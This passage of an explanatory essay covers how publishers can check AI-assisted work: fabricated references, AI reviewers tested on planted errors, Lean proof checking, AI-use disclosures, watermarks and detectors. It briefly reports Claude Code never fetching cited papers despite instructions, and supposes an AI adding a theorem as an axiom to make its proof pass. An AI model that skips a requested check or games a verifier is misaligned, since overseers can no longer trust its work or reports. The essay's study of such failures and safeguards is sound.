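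Xu and colleagues also asked 13 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, to list references in 40 areas of computer science. DeepSeek's model fabricated 14 per cent of its references, the smallest share, while GPT-5 fabricated 51 per cent and Tencent's Hunyuan 95 per cent. Web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers reached the models through a third-party service that may not have activated the companies' own search tools, so the test is weak evidence of how much search helps. Across the models, 28 per cent of references dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99 per cent of those dated 2025. An editor who can check only part of a list should probably start with the newest works.

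Asking a model whether a reference is real cannot replace looking it up. The researchers gave the same 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the models judged only 38 per cent correctly on average. Random guessing would average 50 per cent. The models may have done worse because some of the invalid references resembled famous works. The most accurate model, Baidu's ERNIE, identified all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

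### Whether the source supports the claim

CiteVerifier compares only titles, so it would pass a real study listed with the wrong authors or cited for a finding it doesn't contain. To catch the second error, software has to obtain the source and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built around one, that reads a manuscript and lists its faults. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI reviewers find errors planted in manuscripts. They put 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Ninety of the errors misrepresented a cited paper, from a slightly altered figure to a reversed conclusion. To check each of these claims, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, has to fetch and read the cited paper.

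In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47 per cent of the misrepresented citations, and no other system caught more than 27 per cent. In machine learning it caught 53 per cent, but three systems that never opened the cited papers caught 58 to 60 per cent. The models' training apparently covered the machine-learning literature well enough for them to detect many false claims without checking the sources. More of the machine-learning errors were also ones that anyone familiar with the field could easily spot, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper.

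Reading the source therefore helps most with literature that the model has not already learned, which is also where a human editor is likely to need help. Skepthical still missed about half of the errors. In astrophysics, this was mainly because it had never selected the sentence for checking. A publisher that already lists every claim with its source could give the software that list instead of relying on it to select the claims.

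Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, was one of the other systems. It was instructed to check citations and could have downloaded papers from arXiv, but it never retrieved a paper in the astrophysics test. If a check matters, the publisher has to make the software carry it out and keep a record that it did.

### Testing documentation against the program

A publisher can run the software that a manual describes, so many of the manual's claims can be tested automatically. A test program extracts each code sample, runs it on a clean installation of the documented version and compares the result with the output printed in the manual. Python has included a tool for this, doctest, for more than 20 years. Such tests expose outdated imports like those that Majdoub and colleagues found, and repeating them with every new release catches statements that are no longer true.

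A sample can pass the test even if the manual describes it incorrectly. If the manual gives no output for a sample, the sample passes as long as it does not crash. If the author produced the printed output by running the same sample, the test only confirms that the program still produces that output. Someone still has to compare the output with what the text claims.

Link checkers request each web address and read the code the server returns, such as 404 for a missing page. They raise false alarms when a site blocks automated requests, and they miss working links to the wrong page. They would have passed the false reference that Sakai and colleagues found, which linked to an unrelated paper. Comparing the linked page's title with the title in the text would catch many such cases.

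The options in a manual are just as easy to compare with the program. Suppose a manual lists

--input, --output-format, --verbose

and the program accepts

--input, --format, --verbose, --quiet

The comparison shows that the manual lists --output-format, which the program doesn't have, and leaves out --format and --quiet. The code that reads the options is a better source for the second list than the program's help text, which may also be out of date.

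Comparing lists catches invented options but misses wrong descriptions of real features, which were far more common in *DoGBench*. To expose the false statement about Helm's default, for example, someone would have to write a test that installs an application with Helm 3, upgrades it with Helm 4 and records which method Helm uses. The test would be conclusive, but someone would first have to suspect that upgrades might behave differently.

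### Computer-checked proofs

A computer can check a mathematical argument even more strictly. Authors can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose, and a program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic. Until recently this took so much work that few authors did it. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), AI now lets mathematicians check their own papers with only a subscription to a leading model.

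On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

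About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. The error therefore did not get past a proof checker. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step if someone had written out the whole argument in Lean. The withdrawals are only weak evidence that papers with Lean code are safer. All three came from a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the error could easily have occurred in that group by chance.

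A checked proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, and someone has to confirm that this is the theorem the paper claims. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

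A Lean statement that is true but weaker than the one in the paper is a bigger risk than a false statement, because its proof will pass, whereas nobody can prove a false one. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims as its main result a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

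An expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but some theorems depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

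Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a blogger who tried to check it on an ordinary machine ran out of memory. The check needed a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The blogger kept the code isolated from other files, since AI-generated code could in theory delete them. A publisher testing the code samples in a manual should also isolate them.

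A proof can also pass because it assumes too much. An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it, and an AI system could add the theorem itself as an axiom. A program called Comparator guards against this. According to its documentation, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, a proof passes only if it proves the same statement as a separate reference file, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. A person still has to read the reference file, because a check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended meaning, as Lean's manual acknowledges.

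The kernel may contain a bug, and Lean's has had at least one that could have let a false proof through. According to Lean (2026), comparing the results of independently written kernels exposes bugs that checking with a single kernel would miss. For an ordinary paper, a mismatch between the Lean statement and the text is probably much more likely than a kernel bug.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

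For most published claims, which are not references, code or theorems, the only automatic check is usually a language model that reads the draft. Researchers also test these AI reviewers with planted errors.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Of the 11 systems he lists, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught the fewest, 30. All the systems together caught 93. These figures depend on how hard the planted errors were. Litvak's first set proved too easy for the models, so he replaced it with subtler errors, some of which he made by deleting text. A publisher therefore cannot infer from the 71 per cent catch rate what share of the errors in its own drafts GPT-5.5 would find.

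The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had removed a statement from one paper that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system detected that it was missing. This is a serious weakness because AI drafts often omit information, as in the drug summaries that Eser and colleagues studied. A checklist of what a document must contain is likely to work better, since a person or a model can look for each item.

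GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, but someone has to read its output. It made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. At five minutes per comment, an editor would need more than four hours to follow up the comments on each paper. Using all 11 systems caught 22 more errors than GPT-5.5 alone but produced 3,641 comments, about seven times as many, though many were presumably duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many comments were false alarms, and some must have pointed out real flaws that were in the papers from the start.

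Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by also giving the AI reviewers clean copies of their 30 preprints. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 71 per cent of the planted errors, and 3 per cent of its flags on the clean copies were clearly false. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81 per cent of the errors and Skepthical caught 77 per cent, but 13 per cent of GPT-5.5's flags were false, compared with 4 per cent of Skepthical's. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of flags were false. Flags for mathematical errors were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30 per cent of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning.

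These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers counted only clearly false flags and relied largely on other language models to judge them. *To Err Is Human* used human judges, its own authors, who examined 316 errors that a GPT-5 system had flagged in published papers and rejected 53, or 17 per cent. More than half of the errors the system reports are mathematical, which may explain part of the difference. The system caught 60 per cent of 90 planted errors. Its suggested corrections were right for about three quarters of the mistakes it identified, so an editor should verify any suggested correction.

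The results depend heavily on the choice of model and instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 61 per cent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12 per cent. A 471-word prompt that named the kinds of error to look for raised Claude's catch rate to 53 per cent, but also raised the share of false flags from 1 to 19 per cent. Much longer instructions kept the higher catch rate and cut the share of false flags to 5 per cent.

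Letting the model run code also helped. With the same long instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79 per cent of the wrong numbers in the astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91 per cent when it ran in Claude Code and wrote small programs to redo the calculations. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so a publisher would need to repeat the test with the model it plans to use.

### Can one unreliable system check another?

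The answers from CiteVerifier, code tests and Lean come mainly from outside a language model, so the mistakes language models make are little reason to doubt these checks. Those mistakes are a more serious concern for AI reviewers, which are themselves language models, and how serious depends largely on whether different systems miss the same errors.

Suppose two systems each miss 30 per cent of errors. If they miss them independently, both will miss 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same ones, the second system adds nothing and 30 per cent still escape. For cases in between,

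share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each system misses and r is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent systems to 1 for identical ones. Among six AI reviewers or groups of reviewers, Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. In the example, both systems would then miss 13 to 20 per cent of the errors. A second system is useful, but less than its own catch rate would suggest.

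Systems that work differently are less likely to miss the same errors. For wrong numbers in the astrophysics papers, the correlation between Skepthical's misses and Claude Code's was only about 0.04. Skepthical missed 20 per cent of these errors and Claude Code missed 9 per cent, so together they should have missed about 2 per cent. By contrast, when Litvak ran the same model on the same papers three times, the extra runs found no further errors.

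Adding more systems eventually stops helping. Seven of the 100 errors got past all 11 of Litvak's systems. If the systems had missed errors independently, almost certainly none would have. The systems evidently share a weakness in detecting omissions.

Human reviewers differ more from one another in their criticisms than AI reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped by 21 per cent, and those from two human reviewers by only 3 per cent. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer had raised. But the AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, often because they lacked knowledge of a specialised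 field's conventions or lost track of material in long documents. The researchers concluded that AI reviewers should complement human ones. Because AI reviewers overlap more with each other, a publisher that has one will probably gain more from adding a person than a second AI reviewer.

None of these studies tests the most worrying form of the objection, that the system checking a draft has the same blind spots as the system that wrote it. The planted errors were in existing papers, not in AI drafts. A model that writes a false sentence because it sounds likely may well accept the same sentence when checking it, and so may a model trained on similar text. To find out, researchers would have to collect the natural errors in AI drafts and compare how many the same model, a different model and a person catch. Until then, it is safer to use a model from another company and have it look up each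 claim. Looking up the claims was enough in Lijo's experiment, even though the same company had made both models.

A clean result from an AI reviewer can reasonably shorten the human check. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error and the AI reviewer catches 71 per cent of them. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that a draft with no flags still contains an error is

(0.1 × 0.29) ÷ (0.1 × 0.29 + 0.9) ≈ 3 per cent

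Under Lijo's rule, with the same costs as before, an editor should then spend six to seven minutes on the draft instead of twelve. The editor may save less time than that, because the errors an AI reviewer misses, especially omissions, may also take a person longer to find.

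## Telling readers that AI was used

Readers see the finished page and sometimes a disclosure, but not the checking described so far. A disclosure can cover whether the publisher used AI, for which task, with which tool, what a person checked afterwards, and who is responsible for the result, but few cover all five.

### A vague and a specific disclosure

Imagine a local newspaper article about a town council that plans to raise water charges. The newspaper could disclose its use of AI in one line:

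> We produced this article with the help of AI.

Or it could write:

> We used Claude Opus 5.5 to summarise the council's 84-page budget and draft the section on household bills. Our reporter, Ana Reyes, compared every figure in that section with the budget and every quotation with her recording of the meeting. She did not check the council's forecast of charges for 2028. Tom Hale, the news editor, approved the article and is responsible for it.

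The first version would be true whether the reporter asked a chatbot to fix some commas or pasted in the budget and published whatever came back. Readers cannot tell which parts came from a machine, so they can only trust the whole article a little less. Readers of the second version learn that the section on bills began as a machine's draft, that somebody compared its figures with the budget, and that nobody at the newspaper checked the 2028 forecast. A resident deciding whether to pay for a water meter would want to know that. The name of the tool is probably the least useful detail for most readers, though it would help an editor who later discovers that a particular model misreads budgets.

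Some papers disclose their use of AI in detail. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026), a study of economics working papers, names three models and their tasks. The first drafted the text, the second edited it and coordinated the revision, and the third helped with code and documentary checks. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, gives the tool, the date, the task and the name of the author who takes responsibility.

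Such statements are unusual. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists what a disclosure should contain. Seventy-one per cent expected authors to accept responsibility and 62 per cent expected an account of human oversight, but fewer than half wanted the model named. The researchers then used a language model to analyse 13,867 disclosures from two conferences, ICLR and EMNLP (which covers language technology). Authors accepted responsibility in 23 per cent of the ICLR disclosures and 2 per cent of the EMNLP ones.

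The same computer scientists thought that authors rarely need to disclose using AI to find literature or format references. This exception is worrying because fabricated references can enter a paper this way. Deloitte's late disclosure in Australia did not mention this kind of task.

### How rarely newspapers disclose AI

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The researchers ran every article through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and it classed 9.1 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated. They then examined 200 of the flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed any use of AI, and 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI use.

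If the same proportion holds for all the flagged articles, readers can infer almost nothing from a missing disclosure. The chance that AI had a part in a randomly chosen article is 9.1 per cent, and for an article without a disclosure it is

(0.091 × 193/200) ÷ (1 − 0.091 × 7/200) ≈ 8.8 per cent

These figures depend on the detector, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes it. False alarms are probably rare. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes, though the rate may differ for local news. A second detector gave the same result for only 78 per cent of a sample that Pangram had classed as AI-generated.

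A bigger difficulty is that a detector cannot show what the AI was used for. Pangram classed over 40 per cent of the flagged articles as mixed, and in those the reporter may have written everything and asked a model to tidy the sentences. Many publishers would not require a disclosure for that. So the 193 articles without a disclosure cannot all be counted as rule violations, and some of the reporters may have thought they had nothing worth disclosing.

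### Disclosure in science

The closest comparable result from science is almost identical. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a different detector on 7,251 articles published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged 195 articles, of which six (3.1 per cent) disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing.

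Another nine articles disclosed such help and were not flagged. Fourie found a similar mismatch in economics, where about one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use and only about one in seven papers that disclosed it was flagged. Four in five of the economists' disclosures mentioned work such as coding or data preparation, which does not show in the prose. A detector therefore misses much of the AI use that authors disclose, and counting disclosures only among flagged papers leaves out those in papers that were not flagged.

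Estimates of the share of all papers that disclose AI use vary widely. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, or 0.1 per cent, disclosed using AI for writing. By early 2025 the share had risen to 0.43 per cent, and an estimated 40 or so papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found disclosures in 3.7 per cent of engineering journal articles from 2025, and four in five of those disclosures were at a single publisher. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 64 per cent of submissions to ICLR 2026.

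Part of the explanation may be whether authors have an obvious place to disclose AI use. ICLR encouraged a separate section for it. But asking authors directly is not enough. Perlis and colleagues studied 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals, which ask every author about AI use. Authors declared it in only 2.7 per cent of the manuscripts, though the share rose from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent between September 2023 and May 2025. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, covers 49 BMJ Group journals where disclosure is compulsory. It found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7 per cent of 25,114 submissions in 2024. In surveys from about the same time, 50 to 76 per cent of researchers said they used AI in their work. Some will have used it for other papers or for tasks the journals did not ask about, but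 that can hardly explain the whole gap.

Journals' AI policies do not seem to affect disclosure much. About 70 per cent of the journals in He and Bu's study had a policy, and about two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use came from those journals, which is roughly what you would expect if the policies had no effect. He and Bu suggest that authors are unsure what they have to disclose and fear that editors and reviewers will think less of them.

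### What disclosure does to trust

The fear that disclosing AI use reduces trust is reasonable. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 people judged someone whose use of AI they did or did not know about. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust fell in every experiment, even among people who often used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels in social media, reports that trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

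Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examines why disclosing AI use lowers trust. Their experiment supports a chain of impressions, none of which is about whether the work is correct. Someone who discloses AI use seems to work in an unusual way, which makes them seem less committed to the job, then less authentic, and so less trustworthy.

Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments, with more than 4,000 participants, in which labelling a news story "AI-generated" lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points. The effect is smaller for creative writing. *The authenticity penalty* summarises 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated texts 6.2 per cent lower on average when they believed AI had been involved, a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 0.24. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a text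 labelled as AI-written would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen reader of one labelled as human-written about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect.

Disclosure does not always do harm. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which disclosure made readers trust a research abstract more. Readers who saw no disclosure speculated about who or what had written it.

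It is also unclear how far the penalty is a mistake. Participants in these experiments usually judge the same text with and without a label, so any loss of trust looks undeserved. Newspaper readers don't have that comparison, and for them AI use may be a real warning. Russell and colleagues found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram had classed as wholly AI-generated, compared with 5 of 100 it had classed as human. Readers would have been right to trust the AI-generated group less, even though the groups probably differed in other ways, such as the size of the newspaper. The figures do not cover articles that AI only edited.

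Whether a label helps readers tell true statements from false ones matters more than the average level of trust. The evidence on this is discouraging. When Altay and Gilardi labelled headlines as AI-generated, people rated them as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The researchers thought people had taken the label to mean that no human was involved.

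### Does it help to say more?

If readers assume that nobody supervised the AI, a publisher might regain their trust by explaining what the AI did. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), which also describes Altay and Gilardi's experiment, reports a test of this idea with 40 people. Everyone first read four short news articles without a disclosure. In two further sessions, half of them read articles with a one-line disclosure and the other half read articles with a detailed one. The detailed disclosure listed the tasks AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

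| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The detailed disclosure did not raise trust, and for lifestyle articles it lowered trust. Fewer people wanted to subscribe, although the overall drop could be due to chance. Yet 22 of the participants preferred the detailed version when they saw both, so people may want to know more and then dislike what they learn.

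This is a small experiment, and it can't show which part of the longer statement put readers off. The assurance of human review might have helped while the list of AI tasks did more harm. The session without a disclosure always came first, so people may have checked more sources later because they had got used to checking. Many said they checked sources because the topic interested them. The researchers excluded six of the 40 participants for missing or ignoring the disclosure in at least one session despite instructions to read it, and ordinary readers presumably miss disclosures more often.

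Schilke and Reimann's larger experiments point the same way. Trust fell even when the disclosure used softer wording, such as a statement that a human had reviewed the AI's output, though it may have fallen less. The only addition with some evidence that it helps is a list of sources. Prajod and colleagues mention an experiment in which readers trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, but the effect was weaker when the label came with the article's sources. Readers can check sources themselves, which they cannot do with a statement that a human reviewed the output.

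### The case for and against

Supporters of disclosure argue first that readers are entitled to know. In a Pew survey that Russell and colleagues cite, 76 per cent of Americans said it was important to be able to tell whether AI had generated what they were reading. This argument applies even when the text is accurate. Someone who writes to an advice columnist for a person's judgement has reason to complain if a machine answers, however good the advice is.

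The second argument is that readers who know AI was used can adjust their scrutiny. The extra source checks in Prajod's experiment give this some support. Disclosure can also protect authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an author who has already explained a limited use of AI has some evidence to offer if a detector later flags the paper.

Critics reply that disclosure punishes honest people. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when someone else exposes the use of AI, so silence is a gamble. If disclosing costs an author d in lost trust, exposure costs e, and the chance of exposure is p, then silence costs less on average when

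p < d ÷ e

If being exposed harms an author twice as much as disclosing AI use, the author is better off staying silent unless they expect to be caught at least half the time. Few authors have reason to expect that. Disclosure may also harm some authors more than others. A researcher who discloses using AI for translation may reveal to reviewers that English is not their first language, so Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding such disclosures during review.

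The critics' second objection is that readers can learn little about accuracy from a disclosure. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that what matters is whether an author can understand, justify and defend each claim. Two researchers might both write that they used a model to suggest citations. One read every suggested paper and looked for others the model had missed. The other let the model decide which papers counted as evidence. Their disclosures are the same, but only the first researcher can defend the result.

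This is a strong objection to one-line labels, but not a conclusive one. If unchecked AI text is wrong more often than other text, as the newspaper study suggests, a label can give readers some information about accuracy. But the publishers who check most carefully may also be the ones who disclose, in which case labels would lead readers to distrust the better articles.

Critics worry that authors may disclose AI use instead of checking what the AI wrote. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, the authors took full responsibility for the content and said they had made sure that the AI-generated text met ethical guidelines. A detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. At least some of these authors evidently treated disclosure as a formality. It is unknown whether disclosing led them to check their papers less, because people who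 paste in a standard statement may have been careless anyway.

Two experiments that nobody appears to have published would do much to settle the dispute. In the first, researchers would show readers articles with known errors, with either no disclosure, a one-line AI label, or an account of what somebody had checked. They would then count the false statements that readers believed and the true ones they rejected. Supporters would be right that labels encourage scrutiny if labels made readers believe fewer false statements without rejecting many more true ones, but critics would be right if readers simply believed less of everything. In the second experiment, publishers would require randomly chosen desks to disclose AI use, and researchers would compare them with the other desks on the number of errors published and the time spent on checking.

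In a Wiley survey that Cokyasar cites, the share of researchers who said they used AI in their work rose from 57 to 84 per cent in the year to August 2025. If disclosing AI use reduces trust partly because working with AI seems unusual, that part of the loss should shrink as the practice becomes common. Schilke and Reimann consider this possible but unproven, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*.

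### Disclosing the review

A publisher could also disclose how an article was checked instead of whether AI was used. The newspaper in the example would write only that Ana Reyes had compared the figures with the budget and the quotations with her recording, and that nobody had checked the 2028 forecast. The same statement would suit an article she had written without AI. Readers would learn what they need to judge the figures, and the disclosure would not penalize careful users of AI while sparing careless writers who work without it. The JAMA Network's August 2026 guidance follows a similar principle on responsibility. Authors must answer for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether AI or a person produced it, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

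There is some demand for statements about human review. The computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey cared more about oversight and responsibility than about the model's name, and they thought disclosure less necessary when people had closely supervised the AI. But no experiment described here tested a review statement on its own. Schilke and Reimann's participants who were told that a human had reviewed the work were also told that AI had produced it.

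Leaving the AI tool out of the disclosure doesn't address the objections of readers who oppose AI on principle, and if its use came out later, the publisher would lose more trust than if it had disclosed it. Putting the review statement on the page and the details of AI use behind a link would be safer. Of the 11 people in Prajod's experiment who preferred a one-line disclosure, eight suggested something like this, with more detail for those who want it.

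A review statement can also be false or empty. CNET told readers that its editors had checked its AI-drafted articles, and Microsoft used a label to tell readers that an author had revised the content "as needed", which could mean not at all. The remedy is to name the checks that were done. If Reyes writes that she compared every quotation with her recording, a single misquotation is enough to show that she didn't do it properly, and the misquoted councillor knows to contact her.

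## Provenance marks, AI detectors and labelling laws

A publisher has to choose to write a disclosure, but the tool that makes the content can add a provenance mark automatically. The two main kinds of mark are a signed record attached to the file and a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the content itself.

### Signed records

The best-known signed records are Content Credentials, which follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Microsoft co-founded the coalition in 2021, five years before the garbled Git diagram came to light.

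Suppose a designer uses an image generator to make a diagram for a manual. The generator writes a short record that gives its own name and the date and states that AI made the picture. It also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would come out differently if even one pixel changed. It puts the hash in the record and signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the company behind the generator holds. Anyone can test the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate naming the company. The test has two parts:

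the public key fits the signature on the record

hash of the picture received = hash in the record

If the designer then crops the diagram, the second part fails. An editing program that supports the standard therefore writes a new record that describes the crop and includes the first record, and signs it with its own key. The publisher's website can pass the file on unchanged or add its own record. A reader can then click an icon beside the picture or upload the file to a checking site to see who signed each record.

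A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed this record and that nobody has altered the record or the picture since, but not that the record was true. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign an AI-generated picture as if the camera had taken it.

A signature also has no bearing on accuracy. If people made OpenAI's mismatched GPT-5 charts, as the company said, the charts could have carried a valid record of human authorship.

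### Watermarks

A simple image watermark starts from a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel. The software makes the +1 pixels very slightly brighter and the −1 pixels slightly darker. A detector that knows the pattern then calculates

score = average of (brightness × pattern)

In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses nearly cancel out. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and typically varies by 50 levels, and the watermark shifts each pixel by one level, which nobody would see. With a million pixels, chance moves the score by only about 50 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05, while the watermark moves it by 1. Current systems such as Google's SynthID are more elaborate. Their developers train one neural network to hide a mark and another to find it after someone compresses, crops or recolours the picture.

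Text has no brightness to adjust, so a text watermark has to lie in the choice of words. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green and a red half, and does so afresh at every step. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Someone writing without the key will use about as many green tokens as red ones. For a text of n tokens, a detector calculates

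z = (green tokens − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 4.2, a score that about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would reach by chance. In a 60-token text with the same proportion of green tokens, z is only 2.3, which about one in 100 unmarked texts would reach. The mark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in an exact quotation.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with EU law, commits companies that sign it to watermarking plain text of more than 200 tokens. It concedes that these watermarks may be less reliable than those in very long texts. Because the detector for such text can give misleading results, companies may restrict it to verified experts, including regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Ordinary readers may therefore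 have no way to check a suspicious paragraph for a watermark.

Neither a signed record nor a watermark is sufficient alone, so signatories normally have to use both for pictures, sound, video, and text in a file format that can hold a record. They may also keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produce, to check doubtful items against. The code makes this optional partly because a log of everything people generate is a risk to their privacy.

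### What survives copying

The two kinds of mark fail in different circumstances, which is the main reason for combining them.

| What someone does | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a screenshot of a picture | lost | usually survives |
| Converts a picture to another format | lost unless the software carries it over | usually survives, but heavy compression weakens it |
| Redraws a picture by hand | lost | lost |
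| Pastes or retypes text word for word | lost | survives |
| Rewords text | lost | weakened or lost |

A text watermark survives retyping because it consists of the words themselves, but rewording quickly destroys it. If an editor rewrites half of the 200-token passage above, about 115 green tokens remain (65 in the untouched half and 50 in the other), and z falls to 2.1, a score that about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach. A thorough editor may remove the watermark without meaning to, while a publisher that pastes in a draft unread will preserve it, so the presence of a watermark is to some extent a sign of light editing.

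Marks often fail to reach viewers on social media. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, and it did so in the description, where few people would look. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that platforms had labelled only about 30 per cent of its 516 AI-generated test posts. Both tests measured what users could see, so a missing label does not show whether the platform removed the mark or kept it and ignored it. Labelling may have improved since.

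A missing mark is very weak evidence that a person made the content. A platform may have stripped the provenance record, or the content may come from an older tool that doesn't add marks. Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can usually switch off the watermark.

### AI detectors

When there is no mark to find, editors turn to detectors. A detector is usually a model trained on examples of human and AI-generated content, and it estimates which group a new item resembles. It has no record or secret key to check the item against, so its answer is a guess, though often a good one. The experts who drafted the code call this forensic detection, and in June 2026 they judged that it was not mature enough to meet the legal requirements by itself.

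Error rates differ greatly between detectors and between kinds of text. Pangram, the detector used in the newspaper study by Russell and colleagues, flagged about 0.1 per cent of opinion pieces from before ChatGPT. In a 2025 test with German academic texts, detectors did only slightly better than chance. The 63 university lecturers in that test did no better, recognising 57 per cent of the AI texts and 64 per cent of the human ones.

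The damage done by false alarms depends on how many writers are innocent. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 drafts, of which AI wrote 50, and its detector catches 45 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector also flags about one human draft, so 98 per cent of its flags are right. At 1 per cent, it flags nine or ten human drafts, and 83 per cent of its flags are right. An editor who judged as well as those lecturers would catch 28 or 29 of the AI drafts and wrongly suspect 342 human writers, so only 8 per cent of the suspicions would be right.

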